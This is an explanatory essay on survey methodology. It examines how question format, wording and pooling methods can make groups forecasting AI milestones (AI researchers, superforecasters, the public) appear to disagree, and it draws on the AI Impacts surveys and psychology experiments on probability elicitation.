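# How question format and wording can distort comparisons between groups of AI forecasters

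## Forecaster groups and the ways they are asked about AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 among those asked about machines outdoing people at every task, and a 50% chance by 2116 among those asked about every occupation. The survey assigned these questions at random, so the 69-year gap is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups.

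Surveys like this one are a common way to find out what to expect from AI. The organisers choose a set of people, ask them about future events, and pool the answers into one forecast. Grace and colleagues list nine earlier surveys of AI experts, the oldest from 2009. Some researchers now compare the forecasts of several groups, such as AI scientists and the public. A *forecaster group* is a set of people whose forecasts a study pools and compares with those of another set. When two groups differ, readers tend to conclude that one knows more or has better judgement. The 2023 survey is a reason to be careful about that conclusion, because members of a single pool looked like two groups with sharply different outlooks when they answered different questions.

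### Who the forecasters are

Most surveys of AI experts have gone to people who publish at the large machine-learning conferences, so "AI researchers" usually means that group. Grace and colleagues argue for asking them because they know the technology and have watched its progress at first hand, but caution that they may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI's course. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had already raised a similar concern, citing a long study of political experts who predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. They replied that progress in computer hardware, genomics and several other fields has followed fairly regular trends, which AI experts could exploit, and that pooling many forecasts can improve greatly on those of a random individual.

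A *superforecaster* is a person selected for outstanding accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to qualify. Some superforecasters finished among the most accurate 2 percent in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and the company behind the site then added them to its pool. Their accuracy held up over several years of tournaments, but the questions were geopolitical, and it is hard to say how far the skill carries over to forecasting the pace of a technology decades ahead.

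The panel that Murphy and colleagues run also defines "expert" broadly. They launched it in June 2025 as a monthly survey, and when they first reported on it, its 339 experts were computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies, and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the US public also answer the survey. A scientist whom the organisers found through a well-cited paper, but who now works at a leading AI company, goes into the industry group, whereas the conference-author rule would classify the same scientist as an AI researcher.

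Other studies group forecasters differently. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper, covers academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who focus on AI, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compare US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Company staff see the newest systems early, but they also have a stake in them. The public as a group has no special knowledge and mostly serves as a baseline, though its expectations matter politically whether or not they are accurate.

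People want to know which of these groups to trust because they have to act before the outcome is known. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is acting on some guess about its benefits and harms, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods points out, and the guess of someone involved in the decision may be worse than the pooled guess of people who know the field. Murphy and colleagues say policymakers routinely consult experts, especially when a technology is new and the uncertainty is large. They chose their panel to match the people policymakers would be most likely to ask.

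Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, so Murphy and colleagues mix questions that fall due within months with questions about the far future. They can score the early answers, identify the people who did best, and look at what those people expect in the long run. This assumes that short-run accuracy is some guide to long-run accuracy, which they plan to test. The eighth monthly round of questions ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For events decades away, a reader choosing between groups can judge them by little besides their reputations and their answers.

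### The cumulative forecast curve

A forecast of when something will happen generally covers a range of dates. Someone who expects a laundry-folding robot in about fifteen years will usually allow some chance that it arrives in five and some chance that it takes forty. The *cumulative forecast curve* shows this range by giving, for each date, the probability that the event will have happened by then.

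Take an invented researcher, Ana, and suppose that these are points on her curve for the laundry robot:

| Years from now | Ana's probability that the robot exists by then |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 40 | 90% |
| 50 | 95% |

A forecaster's probabilities should never fall as the period gets longer, because a robot built within ten years has also been built within twenty. In their 2023 data, Grace and colleagues excluded answers from 206 participants whose probabilities fell for longer periods. The curve may flatten below 100 percent if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen.

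A survey organiser can ask about Ana's curve in two ways. In the *fixed-years format*, the organiser names future dates and Ana gives the probability that the event will have happened by each one. Asked about 10, 20 and 50 years from now, she answers 30, 60 and 95 percent. In the *fixed-probabilities format*, the organiser names probabilities and Ana gives the date by which the event has each probability of having happened. Asked about 10, 50 and 90 percent, she answers 5, 15 and 40 years. If F(t) is her probability that the event has happened within t years, the first format collects F(t) for a chosen t, and the second collects the t at which F(t) equals a chosen p.

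Ana's six answers are consistent because they are different points on one curve. Her fixed-years answers put 30 percent at ten years and 60 percent at twenty, so her 50 percent point has to fall between ten and twenty years, and her answer of fifteen does. If she had said thirty, she would have contradicted herself by giving the robot a 60 percent chance within twenty years but only a 50 percent chance within thirty. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues therefore called the two formats "logically equivalent", except that each picks out different points on the curve. Real respondents do not answer like Ana. In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date for machines that can do every task was twice as far away in the fixed-years format as in the other format.

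To compare answers across formats, researchers have to estimate the curve between the points each person gives. In the AI Impacts surveys, the organisers fit a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then average all the curves at each date and report the date at which the average crosses 50 percent.

That pooling step can itself shift a group's date. Suppose a second invented researcher, Ben, gives the laundry robot a 40 percent chance within twenty years and a 50 percent chance within thirty-five. Ana gives it a 60 percent chance within twenty years, so their averaged curve reaches 50 percent at twenty years. But Ana's own forecast reaches 50 percent at fifteen years and Ben's at thirty-five, and the midpoint of those dates is twenty-five years. Murphy and colleagues usually use this second method, taking each person's middle estimate and reporting the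 median across the group. Two studies could therefore publish dates five years apart from the same two forecasts.

### Format, wording and confounds

A question's *format* is the form its answer must take. Years and probabilities are the formats that matter most for forecasting dates, but an organiser can also ask for odds ("1 in 300"), a choice among described scenarios, or the share of other people who will vote for an option. A question's *wording* is how it describes the event, including the definition and any conditions. An organiser can change either one without changing the other. For example, "How likely is a laundry robot within ten years?" and "By what year is a laundry robot 50 percent likely?" differ in format, while "a robot that folds laundry" and "a robot that folds laundry more cheaply than a person" differ in wording.

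The gap between 2047 and 2116 comes from wording. The 2047 date is for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2116 date is for *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The organisers asked each question in both the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, and each published date combines the answers from both.

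Respondents may interpret a question differently even when they all read the same wording. Murphy and colleagues attach detailed rules to each question that define what would count as the event happening, so that forecasters with opposite views cannot both claim afterwards to have been right. They still had to drop one question, about the use of AI in school lessons, after many panelists misread it.

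A *confound* is something that differs between groups along with the thing under study and could by itself produce the observed difference. If a study asks superforecasters for odds and AI researchers for percentages, format is a confound, because a gap in their answers might reflect what they believe or only how they had to express it. Effort can be a confound too. In the first three rounds of Murphy and colleagues' panel, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. All three groups answered the same questions, but anyone attributing a gap between them to knowledge alone would first have to rule out effort. Murphy and colleagues examined the role of effort among the public by comparing its more and less accurate members.

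### The AI Impacts surveys

Much of the evidence on format and wording comes from a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run with outside collaborators. In 2016 the organisers wrote to 1,634 authors from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) replied. In 2022 they invited a random half of the authors who had published at the previous year's NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, and 738 (17 percent) replied. In 2023 they expanded the survey to six venues and sent invitations to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 replies, or 15 percent of the working addresses. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ* in October 2025.

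Most of the people invited never answered, so the organisers tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting who took part. In the 2023 invitation, they described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they offered some recipients $50 and others nothing. Payment raised the response rate substantially, and they then extended the offer to everyone. According to AI Impacts, participation was still uneven, with women taking part at about 66 percent of the overall rate and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84 percent.

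Almost all the questions stayed the same from one survey to the next, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's survey as a rerun of the earlier two. But respondents to the same survey saw different versions of the questions. Half of them, chosen at random, got the fixed-years format and the other half got the fixed-probabilities format, and each person kept one format throughout to avoid confusion. Respondents also got, at random, either the question about all tasks or the one about all occupations. Each survey was therefore a split-sample experiment, in which people are randomly given different versions of a question. Low response rates do less harm to such an experiment than to a description of the whole field. If the researchers who replied are unusual, the published dates may be off for researchers in general, but the unusual people are spread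 evenly over the versions, so a gap between versions still reflects the questions.

### One group or two

Suppose one question format produces dates ten years later than another, and a survey of a single group gives a date of 2045 in the later format. A reader who knows about the shift can treat the answer as 2035 to 2045 and still learn that the group expects the event towards the middle of the century. The organisers can also use both formats and average the results, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues did because they found no clear guidance in the literature on which was more accurate. If the organisers repeat the same questions a few years later, the shift will have little effect on the trend, provided it has stayed the same size.

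If one group of forecasters gives 2045 for an event and a second group, surveyed by someone else in a different question format, gives 2035, the published comparison will show the second group expecting the event ten years sooner. Yet the two groups might have given identical answers to identical questions, in which case the difference in format would account for the entire gap. Readers will instead say that the second group is bolder or better informed, and will look for the cause in its training or interests. Averaging over formats helps only if both groups have answered in both.

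## How a difference in format can pass for a difference in judgment

Two groups' forecasts can differ because the groups hold different beliefs, because they were asked in different formats, or because one group reacts more strongly to its format than the other group would have reacted to it. Writing an answer as the sum of these parts makes it easier to see which of them a study can measure.

### A model of a group's answer

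Suppose a group's answer is a single number, such as the years until an event has an even chance of having happened. The answer of group g in format f is then

answer(g, f) = J(g) + S(f) + I(g, f)

J(g) is the group's judgment, the part of its answer that does not depend on the format. S(f) is the format's shift, which moves every group's answer by the same amount. I(g, f) is the extra shift that the format causes in that group alone. When I(g, f) is not zero, there is a *format-by-group interaction*, and changing the format moves one group's answers more than another's. The model leaves out chance error, which shrinks as more people answer.

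Take two invented groups, engineers and historians, and the laundry robot from the previous section. Suppose an organiser could find out how each group would answer in each format, and that these are the even-odds dates in years from now. (For the fixed-years format, the organiser has fitted a curve to each person's probabilities.)

| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
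| Engineers | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| Historians | 20 | 24 | 22 |

The engineers' date is sixteen years later in the fixed-years format, and the historians' is four years later. Splitting the table into J, S and I requires a convention, because the model has eight unknown terms and the table has only four numbers. The usual convention makes the two format shifts add up to zero, as well as the interaction terms in each row and column. J is then a group's average over the two formats, 28 years for the engineers and 22 for the historians. The format shift, S, is five years earlier for fixed probabilities and five years later for fixed years. The interaction term, I, is three years in size, so the engineers' fixed-years answer is 28 + 5 + 3 = 36 and the historians' is 22 + 5 − 3 = 24.

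### Each group in its own format

Someone who reads two separate surveys may see only two of the four answers. If the engineers answered in the fixed-years format and the historians in the fixed-probabilities format, the published gap is 36 − 20 = 16 years. In general, when group A answers in format 1 and group B in format 2, the gap is

[J(A) − J(B)] + [S(1) − S(2)] + [I(A, 1) − I(B, 2)]

The reader sees only one number, the sum of three differences that the two surveys cannot separate. In the invented example, six of the sixteen years come from judgment and ten from the format shift. If the formats had been swapped, the engineers would have answered 20 and the historians 24, so the historians would have seemed to expect slower progress.

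A reader can correct such a comparison using a format shift measured in an earlier survey, but only if that survey covered the group whose answer is being converted, or people who react to formats in the same way. If an earlier survey of engineers found that the fixed-years format adds sixteen years, the reader can subtract sixteen from the engineers' 36 and get 20, which is what they would have said in the historians' format. If the earlier survey was of historians, the reader subtracts four and gets 32. The corrected comparison then shows a gap of twelve years, although the two groups agree exactly in that format. The AI Impacts surveys measured the shift among AI researchers, so anyone who applies it to superforecasters or the public is assuming that those groups react as AI researchers do.

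### Both groups in one format

Asking both groups in the same format removes a large part of the problem. The gap is now

[J(A) − J(B)] + [I(A, 1) − I(B, 1)]

S(1) has dropped out because it was the same for both groups. The interaction terms stay, since subtraction removes only what the groups have in common. In the fixed-probabilities format, the engineers and historians both say 20, so an organiser who happened to choose that format would report that the two professions agree. An organiser who chose the fixed-years format would report that the engineers expect the robot twelve years later. Each result correctly describes how the groups answer the question in that format, but a reader would be wrong to take either one as a description of what the groups expect in general.

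Groups may react differently to the same question format. Grace and colleagues suggest that subject knowledge and quantitative training may make the researchers they surveyed less likely than lay people to sharply lower their estimates of risk after seeing examples of very unlikely events. This is a guess, and a survey that used only one version of the question could not test it. People who have spent years giving probabilities in tournaments may also handle a probability question differently from people who have never done so, for psychological reasons that laboratory experiments have explored.

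The AI Impacts surveys contain a comparison of this type if the 2022 and 2023 respondents are treated as two groups. To check whether the forecast for HLMI had moved, Grace and colleagues compared only the people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. After they trimmed extreme answers, the even-odds date was about 12.5 years closer in 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The change is well established within that format, but the test could not show whether forecasts in the fixed-years format had moved by the same amount.

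### Both formats in both groups

An organiser can get all four answers by randomly assigning half of each group to each format. The gap between the engineers and historians is then zero in one format and twelve years in the other. The average of the two gaps, six years, is the difference in J under the convention above. The difference between the gaps, twelve years, measures the interaction, and it equals the difference between the engineers' shift of sixteen years and the historians' shift of four.

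The split has to be random within each group. If respondents picked their own format, those who like working with probabilities might choose the fixed-years version, and their opinions about robots might differ from everyone else's. The organiser could not then separate the effect of the format from the views of the people who chose it.

Even a well-run split does not show which format gives more accurate dates, or how people would have answered in a format that nobody used, such as odds. Since each person answers in only one format, the organiser also cannot see how far any individual's answer would have moved in another. Measuring an interaction takes many more respondents than measuring an ordinary gap.

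*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which reports forecasts of when AI systems will have experiences of their own, used both formats with AI researchers and with the public. The 2023 survey also allows such comparisons between subgroups of researchers. Respondents who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. Both groups were randomly assigned to the two formats, so the format shift alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the eleven years come from answers pooled across formats, so the gap could be eleven years in both formats, or close to zero in one and much larger in the other.

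### The 2023 medians as four professions

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the 2023 survey responses as people entered them, before any curve fitting. The table below gives four sets of median answers, which we can imagine came from four professions, all forecasting when machines will be able to do human work better and more cheaply than people.

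| Profession | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Physicists | 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years, 90% at 50 years |
| Economists | 10% by 10 years, 30% by 20 years, 50% by 40 years |
| Lawyers | 10% at 40 years, 50% at 70 years, 90% at 100 years |
| Doctors | 0% by 10 years, 2% by 20 years, 10% by 50 years |

A reader would see a deep disagreement here. The physicists give machines a 50 percent chance of getting there within twenty years, while the economists give them 30 percent and the doctors 2 percent. The economists put the even-odds date forty years away, and the lawyers put it seventy years away. The reader could easily find explanations, for instance that physicists underrate the messy parts of other people's jobs, or that doctors see every day how much of their work is hard to hand over.

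All four "professions" are AI researchers who were randomly assigned to their groups. The physicists are the 875 people who answered the HLMI question (every task) in the fixed-probabilities format, and the economists are the 837 who answered it in the fixed-years format. The lawyers and doctors are the 774 people who answered the FAOL question (every occupation), again split between the two formats. Random assignment can leave small differences between groups this large, but those differences could not plausibly move a median from twenty years to seventy. In the model, J is the same for all four groups, and the disagreement between the physicists and the economists comes entirely from S.

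The two formats conflict more on one question than on the other. The physicists and economists contradict each other directly, because at 20 years one set gives 50 percent and the other gives 30 percent. The lawyers' "50 percent at 70 years" and the doctors' "10 percent by 50 years" describe different points on the curve, so they can sound far apart without conflicting. The two groups are fairly close where they can be compared, with the lawyers reaching 10 percent at 40 years and the doctors at 50. A single curve that stayed at 10 percent from year 40 to year 50 and then climbed to 50 percent by year 70 would fit both groups' medians. To estimate when the doctors would reach 50 percent, an analyst has to extend their curve well past the last year they were asked about, and the result depends on the curve's assumed shape.

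The answers do conflict among the respondents who expect the event soonest. Fifteen percent of the lawyers put the even-odds date at twenty years or sooner, while fifteen percent of the doctors gave the event at least a 30 percent chance by then. A respondent at that rank would therefore be giving the event a 50 percent chance by the same date in one format and a 30 percent chance in the other.

Format cannot explain the disagreement among people in the same cell, because they all answered the same question. Among the physicists, the middle 70 percent of even-odds dates ranged from seven to fifty years away. Two physicists picked at random could easily differ by more than the physicists' median differs from the economists'. Published comparisons of groups hide this spread because they compare medians.

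The table uses medians because a few extreme answers distort the means. Grace and colleagues counted "never" as 100 million years, so a single "never" among a thousand answers adds 100,000 years to the mean. The lawyers' mean even-odds date is about 784,000 years away.

### Format, event and unit

The physicists' questions differed from the economists' only in format, and from the lawyers' only in the event being forecast. They differed from the doctors' questions in both, so we cannot attribute the gap between the physicists' and doctors' forecasts to format or wording alone.

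A format gap and a wording gap should be interpreted differently. Ana's answers in the previous section had to lie on one curve, so if a change of format alone moves the median, at least some people are giving answers that they would contradict in the other format. But if the wording changes the event, a person can give two different dates without contradiction, because they could reasonably expect machines to master one thing decades before another. Adamczewski regards the questions about tasks and occupations as two ways of asking the same thing. Grace and colleagues leave open whether respondents saw them that way, and point out that the questions differed in other respects. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the people asked about occupations had first forecast the automation of particular jobs.

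In the fixed-years format, the two questions also had different final horizons, 40 years for tasks and 50 for occupations. This discrepancy entered an earlier survey by mistake, and the organisers kept it for consistency. As a result, none of the doctors' answers corresponds exactly to the economists' final answer.

The unit used to report a gap is a separate matter from question format, because the analyst chooses it after people have answered. At the twenty-year horizon, the economists gave 30 percent and the doctors 2 percent. An analyst can report this as a gap of 28 percentage points, say that the economists' odds were 21 times as high, or use the same two sets of answers to show that the doctors reached 10 percent forty years later than the economists. All three descriptions are correct, but some sound far more dramatic than others. Adamczewski argues that percentage points are a poor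 measure near 0 and 100 percent, where a five-point difference stands for a much larger difference in belief than it does near 50. Asking people to answer in odds, rather than converting their percentages afterwards, is a change of format and may alter their answers.

Whether group and format interact can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a change of format moves one group's even-odds date from 20 to 40 years away and another group's from 40 to 80. There is an interaction in years, because the second group moved twice as far, but not in ratios, because both times doubled. Researchers who claim that one group is more sensitive to format than another should therefore give the unit.

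Different quantities are easy to confuse when they share a unit. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel that Murphy and colleagues run, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the percentage of votes that panelists predicted as a probability, and it corrected the language after a critic objected.

### Whether there is a judgment behind the answer

In the model, J is something a group brings to the survey, and the format then pushes it one way or the other. Much work on expert forecasts takes the same view. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes elicitation as expressing an expert's knowledge of an uncertain quantity in the form of a probability distribution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses framing effects under the heading of biases in expert surveys, and the term "bias" makes most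 sense if there is an undistorted opinion for the answer to depart from.

AI Impacts also reasons this way in its *FAQ* to answer the worry that people who say 5 percent may mean something far smaller. It argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001 percent would naturally type 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how that person would arrive at 5. Both the worry and the reply assume that the respondent has a real guess and has to find a number for it.

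Other researchers doubt that people generally have such a guess. In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments in which methods of asking that ought to be equivalent produced systematically different preferences. This work led to the view that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. *Belief Assessment* applies a similar idea to probabilities. A person first forms a belief, through judgment and reasoning, and then assesses a probability that qualifies it. A format could affect the number someone attaches to a belief, but it could also affect which belief the person forms. In the second case, there was no earlier belief for the format to distort.

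In the 2023 survey, only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive, and the whole survey took a median of about sixteen minutes. Someone who has never settled on a date has to work one out on the spot. If asked for the year by which HLMI has an even chance of arriving, they might picture the technology arriving and ask how long that would take. If asked for the chance that it arrives within twenty years, they might start from today's systems and consider whether twenty years is enough. The same person can therefore give two honest answers that imply different timelines.

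*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) takes a middle position, arguing that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to build specific preferences out of more basic values. By analogy, a researcher might have firm opinions about how fast language models improve and how slowly robots do, but no opinion about the date of full automation until a survey asks for one. The firm opinions would limit the range of answers the researcher might give, and the format would influence where in that range the answer fell.

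A survey could help settle this disagreement. If formats only distort how people report opinions they already have, there is no particular reason for the shift to depend on how much someone has thought about AI. If people make up their opinions during the survey, the shift should be largest among those who have thought about AI least. It would then be unsurprising if the format shifted the public's answers more than researchers', because the public probably contains more people without a ready answer. AI Impacts already asks test respondents to think aloud while they answer draft questions, and recordings of such sessions could show whether people recall a date or work one out.

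If many answers do take shape during the survey, it becomes unclear what a group's "real view" could be. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on AI timelines "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. Adamczewski pools the answers anyway, arguing that aggregation is necessary to produce useful results, and gives tasks and occupations equal weight. The combined even-odds date is 2073, between the 2047 and 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. Adamczewski adds that a consistent opponent of pooling would also have to object to those two dates, since each already combines fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

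Averaging can also be defended without assuming that respondents have a hidden opinion. When half of each group answers in each format, the engineers' dates are on average six years later than the historians'. This difference describes what people say under stated conditions, so another organiser can check it by repeating the survey. It remains true even if nobody in either group had thought about laundry robots before the survey. J is then just the name of an average, as the convention defined it.

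However, the average gap depends on which formats are included and how much weight each one gets. If the organiser gives the fixed-probabilities format three times the weight of the other, the average gap falls from six years to three. The average may also match neither format, as it does here, where the gap is zero in one and twelve years in the other. An organiser therefore has to name the formats and publish the separate gaps along with the average.

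A forecast can turn out close or far off however the forecaster came up with it. A laundry robot, for example, will arrive on some date or never. But if two ways of asking lead someone to prefer different holidays, there may be no fact about which answer was right. Grace and colleagues count the differences between formats in the 2023 survey as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and these differences would be evidence against it whether respondents already had dates in mind or made them up while answering.

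## Laboratory experiments on how people are asked for probabilities

It will be decades before anyone can check which question format gives more accurate dates for far-future events. Psychologists instead test formats on quantities that they can look up or will soon observe, such as a country's population or next month's temperature. They usually assign people to formats at random, then compare the answers with the true values to see which format was more accurate.

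The two formats from the AI surveys can also be used for such quantities. A *fixed-values* question, such as "How likely is it that Burma has fewer than 25 million people?", gives a value and asks for a probability. The fixed-years format is a special case in which the value is a year. The other format gives a probability and asks for a value, as in "Give a population so low that there is only a 10 percent chance the true figure is lower."

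### Stating an interval and judging one

Many of these experiments measure overconfidence in the ranges people give. If someone gives 90 percent intervals for many quantities, about 90 percent of the intervals should contain the true value. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that in practice between 30 and 60 percent do.

People look far less overconfident in some question formats than in others. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, reproduce an earlier comparison of three formats. People who chose between two answers and then rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent were barely overconfident. Those who gave a probability from 0 to 100 percent that a statement was true were slightly overconfident, and those who had to produce an interval were extremely overconfident.

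Hansson and colleagues then compared two interval formats. Twenty students saw countries drawn at random from a list of 188 and wrote down the smallest interval that they were 50, 75 or 100 percent certain contained the population. Each produced 120 intervals. Another twenty students each received the intervals of one student from the first group and estimated the probability that each interval was correct. The second group overstated the chances by about ten percentage points on average, and the first group was significantly more overconfident. When the second group later produced intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in two further experiments, reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, that the overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged intervals instead of producing them.

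Hansson and colleagues explain the difference without assuming any distortion in memory. Suppose someone who does not know Burma's population recalls four other Asian countries whose populations they do know. If asked how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, they count how many of the four have populations in that range. If one does, they answer 25 percent. The estimate is rough, but across many questions overestimates and underestimates largely cancel.

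If the same person has to give a 50 percent interval, they take the middle half of the four populations. This goes wrong for two reasons. Four countries seldom include the very small and very large ones, so their populations are usually less spread out than those of the countries they were drawn from. The four may also happen to be mostly large or mostly small, which makes the whole interval too high or too low. Hansson and colleagues calculate that, for a bell-shaped distribution, the first problem alone reduces the share of true values inside a 50 percent interval to 39 percent, and the two together reduce it to 34 percent.

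Someone who recalls three countries will give a 100 percent interval that runs from the smallest population to the largest. Burma is equally likely to hold any rank among the four countries, so half the time it is the smallest or largest and falls outside the interval. With n recalled countries, the interval contains the true value with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is still only 75 percent for seven countries. Hansson and colleagues simulated the process with the real populations and also got about half for three countries. If a second person judged such an interval by recalling three countries of their own, about half of those would tend to fall inside it, so that person would answer about 50 percent and be close to right.

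The theory predicts almost no overconfidence among the students who judged intervals, but they were overconfident by about ten points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have recalled many of the same countries. If both had recalled exactly the same ones, the difference between the formats would have disappeared. Juslin, Winman and Hansson developed the theory further in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007).

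A researcher who gives 10, 50 and 90 percent dates for an AI milestone is also producing an interval, so this work gives reason to expect the interval to be too narrow. A small sample of remembered cases could be centred too early or too late, and the theory doesn't predict which way the 50 percent date will be off. In the AI Impacts surveys, however, the 50 percent date also changes with the question format, so sampling from memory can be at most part of the explanation there.

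### Fixed values against fixed probabilities

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared the two formats using a probability wheel, a device that displays a chance as a portion of a circle. In one, the wheel's setting was fixed and people compared values of the quantity with it. In the other, the value was fixed and people compared the event with the wheel to reach a probability. The fixed-values format did slightly but consistently better on several measures, including accuracy and whether a person's answers rose in the right order. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

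Fixed probabilities did better in a larger and more recent study, though on a different measure. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys, five of them on forecasting. One question asked for the value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on May 31, 2024. In the fixed-probabilities format, people gave the values they thought the rate had a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of not exceeding. In the other format, they divided 100 percent among five ranges of values.

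Zhu and colleagues tested which format better identifies good forecasters, using a standard index of reliability that is near 1 when the people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. Across five sets of six questions in the first survey, the index ran from 0.54 to 0.71 for fixed probabilities and from 0.06 to 0.50 for fixed values. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66 percent of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for fixed probabilities, but only 17 percent for fixed values. Their simulations suggest that fixed values did worse because nearly everyone scores well in that format when the outcome is unsurprising, so the scores are a weak measure of skill. When the outcome is surprising, the top scorers may be poor forecasters who put extreme probabilities on the right range by luck.

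The two studies do not contradict each other, because a format can rank forecasters reliably without producing better forecasts. Zhu and colleagues also found that some people misunderstood the fixed-probabilities questions. The five values each person gave should have risen from first to last, but some people gave them in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell like a bell curve. According to the abstract of the preprint, also called *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, mistakes and signs of confusion were more common in that format than in the other.

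Neither study was mainly about dates, but *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a University of Maryland dissertation, examined the curves that analysts fit to fixed-years answers about when something will happen. Gamma curves, the type that AI Impacts uses, fitted people's answers more closely than simpler exponential curves, but the exponential curves gave more accurate forecasts, probably because the gamma curves' extra flexibility let them follow errors in the answers. The choice of curve mattered most when the event came long after the last date in the question, because the curve's assumed shape then determined much of the forecast. The dissertation cautions against treating such forecasts as what the crowd believes.

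### Spreading probability over bins

People give intervals that are too narrow partly because they do not consider values far from their best guess. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tried to make people consider those values by dividing the full range of possible outcomes into bins and asking people to spread 100 percent among them. They then calculated a 90 percent interval from each person's answers. The table compares how often these intervals contained the true value with how often intervals that people stated directly did.

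| Quantity | People | Interval stated directly | Interval from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's high temperature a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The centres of the intervals were no closer to the truth in one format than in the other. The improvement came from covering more of the plausible values. In the election experiment, people who had used bins gave wider intervals when they later stated them directly, about 21 years wide compared with 16. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that the bins had changed how people thought about the questions.

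Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that asking people to fill in bins could widen the intervals calculated from their answers without making them any less confident. Someone faced with a row of empty bins may feel obliged to put something in most of them, including those for outcomes they consider impossible. Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In one of their ten experiments, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in bins, some gave a 90 percent interval and some did neither. Finally, all of them estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the actual score, and chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet on the prediction that paid 40 cents.

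Hu and Simmons expected the bins to lower people's confidence, but over the ten experiments bins usually raised it and sometimes made no difference. They argue that distributing probabilities around a guess reinforces the belief behind it. They also failed to replicate the finding that bins lead to wider intervals later. Their criticism is persuasive because it separates what people believe from what the form leads them to enter. But it does not show that the intervals from bins were worse, and those intervals did contain the truth more often.

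In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog discussion of how to obtain accurate ranges, one correspondent listed much of this literature and concluded that no mathematical correction will work consistently. The correspondent thought the problem was psychological and that some psychological manipulations might help a lot.

### What the question supplies

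A fixed-years question also divides the future into intervals. Using 10, 20 and 50 years from now creates four: within 10 years, between 10 and 20, between 20 and 50, and later than that or never. Someone with no idea when the event will happen might assign 25 percent to each, and so give it a 50 percent chance of happening within 20 years. If the question had used 5, 10 and 20 years, the same habit would have given a 50 percent chance within 10 years. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities.

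In the Washington experiment, Haran and colleagues found signs that the number of bins affected people's forecasts. People who saw twenty temperature bins put some probability in 6.4 of them on average, and people who saw ten used 4.2. The twenty bins were half as wide, so people would have needed about 8.5 of them to cover the same span. They adjusted for the narrower bins, but not enough, so their intervals were narrower. In the Maryland dissertation, group forecasts were more accurate when different people saw different, randomly chosen dates, perhaps because errors caused by any one set of dates averaged out.

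A supplied number can also influence an answer through *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little from it. Someone asked about 50 years from now may begin by imagining the event happening around then, and so give a probability closer to 50 percent than they otherwise would. The fixed-probabilities format supplies no date, so people are likely to start from their own best guess and move too little in each direction when asked for the 10 and 90 percent dates. This would make their range too narrow, as the theory of small samples also predicts.

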